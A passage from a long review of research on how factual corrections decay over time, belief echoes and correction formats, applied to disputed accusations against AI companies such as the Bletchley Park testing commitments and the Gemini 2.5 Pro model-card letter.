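Coppock, Gross and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections and Misinformation*, ran eight such experiments with more than 17,000 participants in the last two months of the 2020 US election campaign. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* reports that 48.9% of the effect of a fact-check remained after one week and 34.3% after more than two weeks. The figures first published, 66% and 50%, were wrong because they came from an earlier version of the analysis that the team never updated. The errata also withdraws the claim that the effect was still detectable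 after two weeks. The interval around 34.3% runs from slightly below zero to 76%, so the data are compatible with almost none of the effect remaining or with most of it remaining.

The corrections behind that average also differed in how long they lasted. The researchers followed six claims for more than two weeks. Fact-checks of five of them had a clear effect at first, but by the end four of those had no detectable effect. The effect of the fifth, a correction about whether Donald Trump had said "Good" to the separation of children, had barely faded. Corrections about a single quotation may be easier to remember, which would be good news for anyone correcting claims about what an AI executive said, but one example is far too few to tell.

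*Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reviews several studies from other countries, and their results are mixed. Fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom still had a measurable effect after two weeks, but fact-checks about COVID-19 in the United States, Great Britain and Canada lost their effect within weeks.

The COVID-19 research also tested repetition. In the American and British surveys, some people read four fact-checks, which rejected claims such as that antibiotics cure the disease or that the virus is a Chinese bioweapon. Others read four unrelated articles. The fact-checks immediately lowered the perceived accuracy of the false claims by about 30% in the United States and 45% in Britain. By the next survey, the researchers found no difference between the groups. The American data rule out a remaining effect of more than about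 0.08 standard deviations, but the British data are consistent with one of about 0.17. The researchers also gave some people the same fact-checks again in that survey, and they worked no better for people who had already read them once.

These percentages measure the gap in belief between people who read the correction and people who didn't. The gap can shrink because people who read the correction drift back to the false claim. But it can also shrink because people who never read it forget the claim or learn the truth elsewhere. In that case the correction only informed its readers sooner, and the shrinking gap harms nobody. This could happen with a claim that appears once and disappears. Drifting back is the greater worry when a claim keeps circulating, as COVID-19 myths did and as an accusation against an AI company does once it becomes a standard talking point.

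### Reminders

When a correction's benefit fades, people who have forgotten the correction would need to be taught it again, but a much smaller prompt might be enough for those who remember it but don't think of it. Je Hoon Chae, Tim Groeling and Hyunjin Song tested such a prompt in two experiments with 6,983 people in total, reported in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026).

According to a Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summary for health communicators, participants in the first experiment saw real claims about politicians such as Adam Schiff and Nikki Haley. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had examined the claims, some of which were true and some false. Participants updated their beliefs immediately, but the effect had largely disappeared when the researchers surveyed them again two weeks later.

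The second experiment tested fact-checks of two misleading claims, that Trump planned to cut Medicare and that Kamala Harris wanted to take funding away from the police. After participants read both fact-checks, the researchers randomly varied the wait before the follow-up to trace how the effect declined over time. They also sent some participants "accuracy reminders", which asked them to keep thinking about whether the claims were accurate but didn't repeat the full fact-check. The effect weakened after about five to seven days without reminders, while people who received them were more likely to retain the correction for up to two weeks.

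The researchers' summary, *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), attributes this to the truth no longer being "top of mind", though people haven't necessarily forgotten it. That fits the retrieval explanation of continued influence, because a prompt that contains little of the correction could hardly help people who had forgotten it altogether. But the reminders may instead have hinted at which answer the researchers wanted, and two weeks is a short time to remember something.

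Repeating the COVID-19 fact-checks did not add to their effect, which seems to conflict with this. The reason may be that people read them a second time only after the effect of the first reading had gone. Much more frequent contact can also work. *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks* describes a programme in South Africa that encouraged people to read or listen to biweekly fact-checks on WhatsApp for six months. Participants absorbed much of the content and became better at spotting new political and health misinformation, particularly when the researchers paid them to keep up. Few readers will follow corrections about AI companies for six months, even if they are paid. If these political results carry over, a correction that a campaign group publishes once and never mentions again will probably lose much of its effect within a week or two.

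### Corrections from a chatbot

Unlike a published correction, a chatbot can respond to a person's own reasons for a false belief. In an experiment by Costello and colleagues, people explained why they believed a conspiracy theory and then discussed it with an AI system instructed to change their minds. Rani and colleagues, in a review of this work, report that belief fell by 22% and that the reduction lasted. The effect disappeared when the system tried to persuade people without giving evidence, so the facts seem to have mattered more than the experience of talking to a machine.

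The advantage of AI dialogue over ordinary text may not last. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) focused on the misconception each participant held most strongly. Some participants discussed it with an AI system, some read a textbook passage, and a control group talked to an AI system about something neutral. The researchers measured belief immediately afterwards, after ten days and after two months. The control group held the misconception most strongly every time, so both kinds of teaching still had some effect after two months, much longer than most political fact-checks last. But the difference between the dialogue and textbook groups shrank over time.

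Rani and colleagues also ran their own month-long study of whether these conversations teach people to recognise false news without help. The 67 participants judged pairs of headlines and pictures, half real and half fabricated, and then discussed each pair with GPT-4o for up to nine rounds. The researchers had already removed the items that GPT-4o misjudged, so its advice favoured the correct answer. Accuracy was 21% higher with GPT-4o's help. When participants judged new items on their own, they did 15.3% worse in week four than at the start, mainly because they missed more fabrications.

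Rani and colleagues suspect that people came to rely on the system. They may be right, but all the participants used it, so we can't rule out tiredness, boredom or harder items in the last session. The study does show fairly well that people can be corrected many times without getting better at spotting the next error. If a chatbot talks someone out of believing that Anthropic called for a global pause, that person could still fall for the next exaggerated headline.

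### What carries over to AI companies

None of the experiments in this section corrected a claim about an AI developer, and apparently no published experiment has. The closest is probably the one about a fictional firm accused of dumping chemicals, but participants could not have had an opinion of that firm beforehand. Applying these results to Google, OpenAI or Anthropic therefore requires several assumptions.

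One assumption is that people respond to corrections about a technology company roughly as they do to corrections about a politician, a vaccine or an imaginary warehouse. Corrections have reduced false beliefs about very different subjects in several countries, so it seems safe to assume that the effect would go in the same direction. But the average effect differs several-fold between the subjects researchers have tested, so it doesn't seem safe to assume that its size would be similar.

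Another assumption is that the correction is clear and true. The experimenters chose claims that they or professional fact-checkers could show to be false. Hao's mistaken water figure is similar, but the accusation about a broken promise to Britain's AI Safety Institute is much less so, because nobody can refute it as cleanly. People will probably, and rightly, change their beliefs less in response to a correction of that accusation.

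We would also have to assume that people read corrections as carefully as they do in experiments. A separate 2020 meta-analysis by Walter and colleagues on political fact-checking, quoted in Chan and Albarracín's reply, found that effects on belief became negligible as studies came closer to real-world conditions. Many corrections about AI companies are short replies on social media, and these look particularly weak. *The Small Effect of Short User Corrections on Misinformation* describes an experiment with 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom. Short corrections from other users reduced belief slightly in Brazil and India, often by too little to be statistically significant, and by even less in the United Kingdom. Adding a link to a fact-check made little difference.

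We also can't infer much about trust from results about belief. In the corrected analysis of the election experiments by Coppock and colleagues, fact-checks changed beliefs roughly thirteen times as much as they changed feelings towards the people and institutions concerned. Chatbots add a further complication, because a person who asks ChatGPT about an accusation against OpenAI is asking the accused company's product.

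A direct experiment is quite feasible but would have to be large. Suppose that correcting a claim about an AI company has an effect of *d* = 0.39, as in the science data, and that this effect fades as the effect of the election fact-checks did. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need about 15.7 ÷ *d*² people in each group.

| When researchers measure belief | Assumed effect (*d*) | People needed per group |
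|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.39 | about 100 |
| After one week | 0.19 | about 430 |
| After more than two weeks | 0.13 | about 880 |

With the usual three groups, the longest follow-up would need more than 2,600 people who all came back for the final survey.

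## Whether a cleared company stays under suspicion

In the election experiments described earlier, fact-checks changed people's beliefs much more than their feelings towards those involved. The false claims may have hardly affected feelings in the first place, or the feelings they caused may have persisted after beliefs changed. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only by including a comparison group that never saw the claim.

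### Belief echoes

The political scientist Emily Thorson made that comparison in *Belief Echoes* (2016), using false claims about politicians. In three experiments, negative information kept shaping attitudes after a correction had discredited it. A belief echo is a changed attitude towards a person or organisation that outlasts belief in the false claim that caused it. In the invented Larkfield story, Ruth's two missing trust points are a belief echo, whereas blaming the "buried" tests for the bad medical advice is continued influence.

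In an experiment by Thorson, participants read a false allegation that a fictional candidate had taken donations from a convicted felon. Those who also read a correction still rated the candidate lower than people who never saw the allegation. According to the summary in *Did he or didn't he?*, this happened only when the candidate belonged to the party that the participant opposed. Thorson also found this lingering effect when the correction came immediately, so a journalist who corrects a claim in the next sentence may still leave readers with a lower opinion of the person it was about.

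Thorson's doctoral dissertation, also called *Belief Echoes* (2014), describes two kinds of echo. In an affective echo, the allegation makes a stronger impression than its correction, mostly without the person noticing. In a cognitive echo, the person knows that the claim is false but reasons that it makes other bad things about the candidate more likely to be true. Thorson found affective echoes among supporters of both parties. Cognitive echoes were more common when the claim fitted what people already thought.

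A cognitive echo can be a reasonable inference. If badly run companies attract more accusations of every kind, even a false accusation is weak evidence that a company is badly run. But if campaigners mostly accuse whichever company is most famous, a false accusation is almost no evidence of how that company behaves. An affective echo can't be justified this way, because the person hasn't drawn any inference.

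### Impressions that recovered

Other psychologists have looked for the same effect and not found it. Ecker and Rodricks (2020), in *Do False Allegations Persist?*, had participants read about a fictitious university student's behaviour, most of it neutral, such as playing social tennis. Some participants also read that he had slapped his girlfriend. After the researchers retracted this allegation, it did not affect how participants rated his character or what they expected him to do, even when his name suggested a cultural background that people stereotypically associate with domestic violence. The only hint of a lingering effect came from an indirect measure, participants' ratings of the student's face.

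Amy Mickelberg and colleagues designed the three experiments in *Did he or didn't he?* to make an echo more likely. About 300 Americans in each experiment read 27 statements about a man called John, supposedly from four of his acquaintances. The thirteenth statement accused him of something bad. A control group read a neutral statement instead. The fifteenth statement gave a detail that the accusation would explain. For example, participants who read that John had an affair with his best friend's wife later read that he and his own wife had met a marriage therapist. For one group, the nineteenth statement retracted the accusation. At the end, everyone rated how likeable John was on a seven-point scale.

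| Accusation | Points lost without a retraction | Points still lost after a retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Had an affair with his best friend's wife | 0.74 | 0.15 (could be chance) |
| Kicked his dog hard in the head | 1.51 | 0.31 |
| Cut down his neighbours' beloved tree | 0.69 | None (0.08 gained, could be chance) |

The retraction removed about 80% of the damage in both the affair experiment and the dog experiment, though Mickelberg and colleagues count only the dog experiment, of the three they ran, as showing a lasting effect. The dog accusation did twice as much damage as the affair accusation, so the remaining fifth was large enough to detect. By the sample-size formula given earlier, reliably detecting the remaining damage in the affair experiment would have taken about 400 people in each group, and the researchers had about 100. They also tested whether the leftover effects in the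 affair and tree experiments were negligible, and the test did not show that they were. Pooling all three experiments gave an average loss of 0.13, with an interval running from a loss of 0.35 to a gain of 0.09.

### Why the experiments disagree

Mickelberg and colleagues raise the possibility that the echo is real but so small that experiments of the usual size often miss it. Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024) used a more sensitive design in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*. Participants read short biographies of many fictional candidates and then two mock social media posts about each. Some candidates got an accusation of misconduct and a refutation, some got an accusation and a neutral post, and the rest got two neutral posts. Each participant rated candidates of all three kinds, so the researchers could compare ratings made by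 the same person, and differences in how harshly people judge didn't affect the comparison.

In both experiments, with 437 and 517 people, participants rated cleared candidates lower than candidates nobody had accused. Some 20 to 30 minutes later, the gap was about half as large as the amount it varied between people, and it was about the same size after two days. Participants were also less likely to vote for the cleared candidates in imaginary elections.

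The lower ratings persisted when the researchers counted only candidates whose posts the participant later recognised correctly, so forgetting the refutation can't be the whole explanation. But some participants may have recognised a refutation and still doubted it.

Another proposed explanation is that echoes occur only when people already have some suspicion. Thorson's participants could already distrust a politician from the other party, while nobody has any expectations of John. In another experiment by Mickelberg and co-workers, a retracted diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression continued to harm impressions of a patient, perhaps because it fitted an existing stigma. Ecker and Rodricks' result is some evidence against this explanation, since a name that evoked a relevant stereotype produced no echo there. Cohen and colleagues' candidates also showed few signs of party affiliation,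 so hostility to the other side can't account for their results, though a general distrust of politicians could.

The type of accusation may matter too. Kicking a dog is cruel, and people may think cruelty reveals more about character than dishonesty does. Mickelberg and colleagues admit that this explanation is speculative. Slapping a girlfriend is also cruel, yet Ecker and Rodricks' participants completely discounted that accusation.

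It seems most likely that a little suspicion remains, but too little for many experiments to detect. The setting probably matters too. People reading about John had one man to think about and a retraction with the word "NOT" in capitals, whereas Cohen and colleagues' participants had to distinguish among many candidates. Following the news about several AI companies is more like the second task.

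### From people to companies

The best-known experiment on a company concerned a rumour that McDonald's put worms in its burgers. Tybout, Calder and Sternthal (1981), in *Using information processing theory to design marketing strategies*, found that refuting the rumour directly didn't work, but two less direct strategies did. People who disbelieved the rumour still felt less positive about eating at McDonald's. research@hec, a magazine of the French business school HEC Paris, quotes David Dubois on a similar finding. After a rumour that a restaurant served worm meat, denying it made people no more willing to eat there than staying silent did.

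These results are a poor guide to accusations about broken promises. The thought of worms can spoil someone's appetite even if they are sure there are none in the food. Trust in a company's safety commitments depends much more on what people think the company has done, so a correction ought to work better.

*Familiarity backfire effects?*, by Nibat, Trendel and colleagues (2026), covers a wider range of accusations in five newer studies with 4,337 participants. The studies used false stories that had circulated about companies, such as the claim that Procter & Gamble gave profits to the Church of Satan. Some participants saw the stories with a label saying that independent fact-checkers had found them false. In one study, the researchers attached half the stories to invented companies, and a separate group rated all the companies without reading any stories. The ratings below, on a seven-point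 scale, are for stories that participants saw twice.

| Companies | No stories | False story, no label | False story, labelled false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 5.45 | 3.87 | 3.88 |
| Invented | 4.63 | 3.33 | 3.60 |

Taken at face value, the results mean that the label undid about a fifth of the damage to invented companies and less than 1% of the damage to well-known ones. That would be a very large belief echo, but there are good reasons to doubt it.

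The label lowered belief in the stories about well-known companies only from 2.51 to 2.09, on a scale from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). Many participants evidently still thought the stories might be true, which is an ordinary reason to think less of the companies.

The comparison with the group that saw no stories is also unfair. Everyone else read 24 damaging headlines, half of them true, and rated each company straight after a headline about it. That could lower their ratings whatever they believed. Consistent with this, belief in the stories correlated only weakly with ratings of the companies across the studies (−0.08 to −0.23). A better control group would have read the true headlines and none of the false ones.

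The researchers randomly assigned people to see labelled or unlabelled stories, so the comparison between the two groups is sound. It shows that a bare "false" label does little to improve a well-known company's reputation. In two further studies, where people could not see the label while giving their ratings, the label raised ratings by 0.19 and 0.22 points. These gains are real but small, and the labels gave no explanation.

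Thorson worried that correcting a claim in public could harm its target by spreading the claim to people who hadn't heard it. Nibat and colleagues tested part of this with 1,400 people, some of whom first saw a story labeled "false" and later saw it again without the label. They believed it less than people who never saw the label (1.77 against 2.31) and rated the company slightly higher. This result is reassuring when a claim is going to reach people anyway. But it doesn't show that they thought as well of the company as they would have if they had never heard the claim, so Thorson's concern still applies to accusations that few people have noticed.

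Firms and people probably differ in two ways that make an echo more likely for Google than for John. First, an accusation against a firm usually concerns an event with consequences, like the chemical dumping in the experiment described earlier, so withdrawing it leaves something unexplained. Mickelberg and colleagues think a retraction about an individual is easier to absorb because a person's behaviour usually has many possible explanations. Second, readers already have opinions about large technology companies, so a new accusation can fit what they suspect. This is an inference, since nobody in these experiments read an accusation about AI safety.

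### What the companies promised Britain

Experimenters can clear John completely because they invented him, but real companies are seldom cleared so completely. An example is the accusation about Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "committed to give early or priority access" to their models for research and safety, as BusinessCloud reported. The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted it was unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

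Sunak (2023) made a broader claim on 2 November, at the end of the summit at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, he announced a "landmark agreement" under which governments and AI companies would jointly test the safety of new models before release. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to deepen Britain's "privileged access" to their models. The UK government's press release that day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, includes statements from Amodei and from Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind. Both welcomed the new institute but did not mention giving it models before release.

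The UK government's published session text is worded much more cautiously. It lists ten industry participants, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Together with the governments, they "recognised the importance" of collaborating on testing and expressed a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice. The more specific passages make governments responsible for seeing that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries" before and after deployment. An American company could read this as leaving the job to the American government, although the text adds that it does not limit the responsibilities of governments in other countries where people use the models.

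Some press coverage described a firmer agreement than the published text did. UKTN (2023) wrote on the day that it was unclear whether the agreement was voluntary or binding. Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* reported that the companies had signed a non-binding agreement to let government regulators inspect their technology, but the text doesn't mention anyone signing anything. By April 2024, the Jersey Evening Post's *UK and US to partner on safety testing AI models* described a voluntary scheme that would let safety institutes test new models before release. These readings were understandable given what Sunak had said.

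Doubts about a claim are easily lost when people retell it. In one experiment, researchers asked a chain of people to pass on a rumour that a restaurant's burgers contained worm meat. According to Kellogg, Northwestern University's business school, people passed on the rumour but not their doubts about it, so it came to sound like fact.

### The accusation and its revision

In spring 2024, Politico reported that the arrangement was not working. OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models, and four people close to the matter said neither had given the institute access for testing. Anthropic had released Claude 3 in March without letting the institute test it first. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that testing before deployment was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and that the company was working with the institute on how to do it.

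The Center for AI Safety then told its newsletter readers that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had "all failed to share their models" with the institute before deployment. This claim went further than Politico's reporting on OpenAI and Meta, which was about models that had not yet been released. The Center called the episode "a strong signal that AI companies should not be trusted" to keep safety commitments that conflict with their business interests, and argued for making such commitments legally binding.

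A reader challenged this in a comment on the newsletter on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. The reader had found no good source for the commitment and suspected that Politico had made it up or that the story had changed in the retelling, but hadn't heard anyone at the companies deny the commitment either. One of the newsletter's writers replied that the companies had probably made some verbal agreement and broken its spirit, but that it would be wrong to say they had violated "specific concrete commitments released in writing". When a commenter suggested that the agreement was only the summit's session on safety testing, the writer accepted that this was possible and that, if so, the companies had not violated it.

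The author then rewrote the newsletter's first paragraph and announced the change in a comment, not in the newsletter. The new opening is better because it cites Sunak's announcement for the commitment and Politico's reporting for its collapse. But it still refers to "these commitments" and doesn't tell readers that the published text contains no promise to hand over models. The newsletter also still has the paragraph saying that AI companies should not be trusted.

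The evidence for the different parts of the story varies a great deal:

| Claim | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sunak announced an agreement to test models before release | Established | His published speech |
| The session text contains no explicit promise of access to unreleased models | Established | The text itself |
| The companies made a firmer promise in private | Disputed | Sunak's wording and the companies' failure to deny it, but no document |
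| Anthropic released Claude 3 without prior testing by the institute | Reported, and not denied in Clark's quoted remarks | Politico |
| OpenAI and Meta had given the institute no access to their next models | Rests on unnamed sources | Four people who spoke to Politico |
| People at the institute said that the companies had made such commitments | Anonymous hearsay | One commenter's memory of conversations |
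| Politico was badly wrong, and Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing models early | Anonymous hearsay | Another commenter, citing unnamed people at the institute and at OpenAI or Anthropic |

The last two rows come from a separate online discussion, and they point in opposite directions. Neither should count for much.

The newsletter's author took the companies' silence as evidence of an agreement, reasoning that they would otherwise have denied it to Politico. This is weak evidence, because a company still negotiating with a new government body has a good reason not to contradict the prime minister in public. Still, Sunak is unlikely to have announced an agreement without any basis. Some companies probably said something encouraging in private, and outsiders can't tell whether it amounted to a promise.

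If the companies made no promise, their behaviour would show that they don't always volunteer for outside testing when it is inconvenient. That supports binding rules about as well as the Center's original accusation did, but it isn't evidence that the companies break their word. The revised newsletter corrects the premise and keeps the conclusion, much as Ruth did with Larkfield. One participant in the separate discussion warned that accusing companies of breaking promises they never made weakens their incentive to keep real ones.

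A reader has a belief echo only if they became convinced that there was no promise and still distrust Anthropic because of this episode. Others may still distrust the company because they never saw the change, or because they concluded, reasonably, that a private promise remains possible. Nobody surveyed the newsletter's readers, so the size of any echo is unknown.

Counting how often people repeated the claim of a firm promise after seeing the challenge would be a rough substitute for a survey, but apparently nobody has done this. All the press reports cited above appeared before the challenge, so they can show how belief in a firm promise spread but not whether it survived. The newsletter's own conclusion is the only documented case of the belief surviving.

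OpenAI and Anthropic later made formal agreements with the American AI Safety Institute. According to Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government*, these agreements give the US government access to major new models before general release. Anyone who accused either company of ignoring them could at least cite an announced agreement.

### The Gemini 2.5 Pro letter

An accusation against Google DeepMind in August 2025 had a much firmer basis. The campaign group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British lawmakers accused the company of violating its safety commitments when it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Nolan (2025) reported the letter and the company's answer in the Fortune article *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

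The lawmakers relied on the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a published document that Google and other companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. (Nolan's article wrongly puts the summit in February.) The signatories promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments, and to disclose whether outside organisations, such as government safety institutes, had taken part in testing.

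Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes how it built and tested a model. It published a six-page card three weeks later and a longer report in late June. The lawmakers called the delay a "failure to honour" the Seoul commitments and "a troubling breach of trust". They also objected that the card had no substantive detail about outside evaluations, and that Google had refused to confirm whether the model had been tested by government bodies such as Britain's institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute.

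A Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company stood by its testing and reporting and was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made in Seoul. The spokesperson said that the company's models go through rigorous safety checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that this was true of Gemini 2.5. However, Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 with AISI only after releasing it on 25 March. A year earlier, the Center for AI Safety had named Google DeepMind as the only company giving AISI access before deployment.

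The disagreement is about what the commitments required, not the dates, which Google doesn't dispute in its reply. The promise to report publicly sets no deadline, and Google described the March version as a "preview". The lawmakers seem to have seen this weakness, because they asked Google to define deployment as the moment when a model becomes publicly accessible and to publish safety reports on a set timetable. Whether a three-week delay broke the commitment is therefore partly a matter of judgement, though a safety report seems of little use to the public if it can come out long after the model.

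The complaint about outside testers is stronger. Google had promised to disclose whether governments took part in testing, and it declined to answer when a reporter asked. In August, five months after the release, Google supplied some of the missing information. A campaigner could now correctly write that Google took five months to say whether the institute tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, but would be making a new error by writing that Google "refuses to say." Readers can check both claims against published statements, but they can't check whether a company made a promise in private at Bletchley Park.

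## Which form of correction works best

A campaigner who finds a mistake in what they published about an AI company has to decide how to word the correction and what to do with the original text. The table shows six ways of correcting the invented claim about Larkfield AI.

| Form | What readers would see |
|---|---|
| Bare retraction | "Larkfield did not delete its failed safety tests." |
| Refutation | "Larkfield did not delete its failed safety tests. It moved them to a new archive, and an outside auditor has them all." |
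| Refutation with the cause of the error | The refutation, plus: "I had searched only the old archive." |
| Truth sandwich (fact, error, fact) | "An outside auditor has all of Larkfield's failed safety tests. I wrote that Larkfield had deleted them, which is false. It moved them to a new archive." |
| Dated correction note | The corrected post, plus: "Corrected on 12 May. An earlier version said that Larkfield had deleted the tests." |
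| Silent edit | The corrected post, with no sign of the change |

The forms overlap, since a dated note can contain either a bare retraction or a full refutation. Most experiments comparing wordings have found small differences or none, but there is fairly good evidence that the effect of a refutation lasts longer than that of a bare retraction.

### How much explanation helps

*The Debunking Handbook 2020* (Lewandowsky and colleagues) advises against simply saying that a claim is untrue. This advice rests partly on two experiments in *The effectiveness of short-format refutational fact-checks* (Ecker, O'Reilly and co-workers, 2019), which compared a simple "false" tag with a refutation of at most 140 characters, then the length of a tweet. The tag lowered belief in false claims and did not backfire. The refutations lowered belief no more than the tag after a day, but they lowered it more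 after a week. At both delays, people who read the refutations relied less on the false claims in their reasoning.

Longer refutations have also worked well. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* cites work in which refutations of about 500 characters were more effective than simple retractions. It also describes a ten-page text that reduced belief in myths about autism treatments. That text combined explanation with warnings, graphics and several other techniques, so we can't tell how much the explanation contributed.

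One experiment found no added benefit from explaining why a claim is false. According to the review *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings*, Lithander and colleagues corrected myths about the brain in three ways. Some participants read only "This statement is false", others also got an explanation averaging 56 words, and a third group got the explanation with a picture. All three corrections reduced belief in the myths about equally, and their effects were still similar a week and a month later. The review calls this result "highly puzzling". The explanations may not have helped because a myth about the brain, unlike an accusation of concealment, seldom explains a particular event, so people can give it up without needing another explanation.

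Once a correction includes some explanation, adding more may not help much. *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe* (2021) tested corrections on 2,228 survey participants who had said they would share a false story. It made little difference whether the explanation was simple or detailed, or whether the wording was direct or hedged. A campaigner with room for only one more sentence should therefore probably use it to say what is true.

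### Saying how the mistake happened

Lewandowsky and colleagues also recommend explaining why people believed the mistaken information. Connor Desai and Reimers tested two such explanations in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*. They showed 365 Americans the warehouse fire story as a series of tweets. One group read no correction. The other groups read either a plain correction, a correction that blamed an honest mistake, or a correction that blamed a lie.

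People who read no correction referred to the paint and gas about three times as often as those who read one. The share who remembered the correction but still used the false claim at least once was 27% after the plain correction, 23% after the "mistake" version and 28% after the "lie" version. A second experiment with 158 people also found no detectable benefit from either explanation.

The "mistake" version could still have a useful benefit, because the estimates are imprecise. The first experiment's results are consistent with it producing anywhere from about 44% fewer references than the plain correction to 32% more.

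The story mattered much more than the wording of the correction. The second experiment added a report of a van crash that wrongly blamed a drunk driver. Depending on the correction, 18% to 25% of the crash story's readers remembered the correction but still blamed drink, compared with 50% to 81% for the equivalent error in the warehouse story. The researchers had matched the two stories for structure and length, and could only speculate about why the results differed. The success of a correction about an AI company may likewise depend more on the accusation than on the correction's wording.

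### The truth sandwich

Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest stating the fact, then the myth, then explaining the fallacy, and finally repeating the fact. They argue that opening with the truth lets the writer frame the message, but they cite no study showing that this order works better. They limit the advice to facts that are short and clear. When the facts are complicated, they suggest first explaining why the myth is false.

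There are also reasons to start with the error. A reader who has the false claim in mind may be more likely to notice that the correction contradicts it, and people often remember best what they read last, which would be the correction. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* later tested the order. Briony Swire-Thompson, John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker, who co-wrote the Handbook, worked on the paper with two other researchers.

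| Participants | Corrections | When they were tested | Error first or fact first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 588 Americans | About 560 words on climate change | Immediately | No clear difference on two of three measures; fact first did better on the third |
| 1,002 students on an online course | Video lectures on climate change | At the end of the course | No difference |
| 99 online workers | About 65 words each on subjects such as alcohol and flu | Immediately | No clear difference |
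| 197 undergraduates | The same short texts | After one or three weeks | Error first did slightly better |

In the experiment with undergraduates, differences between formats accounted for at most about 2% of the variation in the results. Including the group that got no correction raised this to 28%, so correcting the claims mattered far more than the order. But every version included an explanation, so these experiments can't show that a bare retraction works as well as a refutation.

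The exception in the first experiment was a question that asked participants to estimate what share of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The correction gave the answer as 97%. Participants who read the fact first gave an average estimate of 89%, compared with 77% for those who read the myth first. This was a single question, and the later experiments did not show a general advantage for starting with the fact. Still, short, memorable figures should benefit most from coming first, so the result could matter to anyone correcting a number.

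*The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* (2025) reports a more direct test, in two experiments on cancer myths with 1,046 people in total. *Supplementary Materials for Truth Sandwich* includes the texts for the myth that living in a polluted city raises the risk of lung cancer more than smoking does. The truth sandwich began with the statement that outdoor air pollution causes roughly one in ten cases and smoking nine in ten. Its second paragraph stated and rejected the myth, and its third gave figures from another study. The other version used the same three paragraphs but swapped the first two.

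Both versions worked very well. The truth sandwich had no advantage immediately or after two weeks, and the analysis gave positive evidence that the formats were equally effective, as the researchers had predicted before collecting the data. Other work, such as *Debunking nutrition myths* (2023), has found that truth sandwiches reduce agreement with false claims, but that doesn't show they work better than an ordinary refutation.

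A truth sandwich may earn more goodwill from readers than other formats. Wouters (2025), in *Beyond Belief Correction*, randomly assigned 752 Dutch participants to read fact-checks of a disputed health claim. Those who saw a truth sandwich thought better of the fact-checkers' intentions and showed the least resistance to reading further fact-checks. Wouters suggests that a classic format may be preferable when the main aim is to correct beliefs. A campaign group that readers suspect of bias might value that goodwill. But Wouters studied fact-checkers, and readers may react differently to someone correcting their own mistake.

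Other presentation choices seem to matter little too. *Combatting rumors around the French election* (Fazio, Hong and Pillai, 2023) tested real fact-checks from the 2017 campaign. Whether the headline was a question or a denial of the rumour made no difference, and neither did the number of newsroom logos around the article (one, four or seven). Readers ignored an icon identifying the type of misinformation. They forgot many of the details, but still believed the rumours less a week later.

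### Showing the error beside the correction

A correction can repeat the error, state only the truth, or do both. *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* (Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues, 2025) compared these options using real false headlines. Some contained a wrong number, such as a 25% rise in petrol prices over half a year when the true figure was 15%. Participants read the false headlines, then saw the false detail labelled as false, the true detail labelled as true, or both, one after the other. The researchers measured belief immediately and again after a week (351 people) or a month (369 people).

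Immediately after the corrections, people who had seen only the true detail believed the false headlines more than people who had seen only the false detail or both details, by a *d* of at least 0.40. Corrections with both details worked best at both later tests. After a month, they outperformed each single-detail format by a *d* of at least 0.21, though all three formats still worked better than no correction.

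Participants saw each detail for eight seconds, so some of the advantage of seeing both may come from having twice as long to read. But people who saw both were also best at remembering that the headline had been corrected. When participants did not remember this, their belief was often back at its starting level after a month, and sometimes above it. This supports putting the old figure and the new one together, such as "15%, not 25%".

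The experiment also suggests that silent edits should work no better than the true-only format, and probably worse, because a reader who returns to the page sees only the true detail, without even a label saying that it corrects something. Someone who never returns learns nothing from the edit. With a dated note, returning readers at least learn that what they remember is wrong, and people who quoted the old version can see why their quotation no longer matches. These are inferences from an experiment on labelled headlines, which did not compare notes with silent edits.

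One argument for silent editing is that a correction note introduces the false claim to people who have never heard it. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) tested this. In one experiment, people who had seen neither a claim nor its fact-check rated their belief in the claim 4.29 on average. Those who saw only the fact-check averaged 2.37 when tested immediately and 3.99 when tested later. The benefit mostly wore off, but the fact-check did not leave new readers believing the claim more. The experiment measured only belief, so it doesn't settle Thorson's concern about the target's reputation.

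Correcting only false claims can also make people doubt true ones. In the experiment with undergraduates, people who read only corrected myths about a subject later gave true statements about it lower truth ratings than people who had read nothing about it. A campaigner who corrects a long list of false rumours about OpenAI should therefore probably include some accurate criticisms too.

### A thousand times too much water

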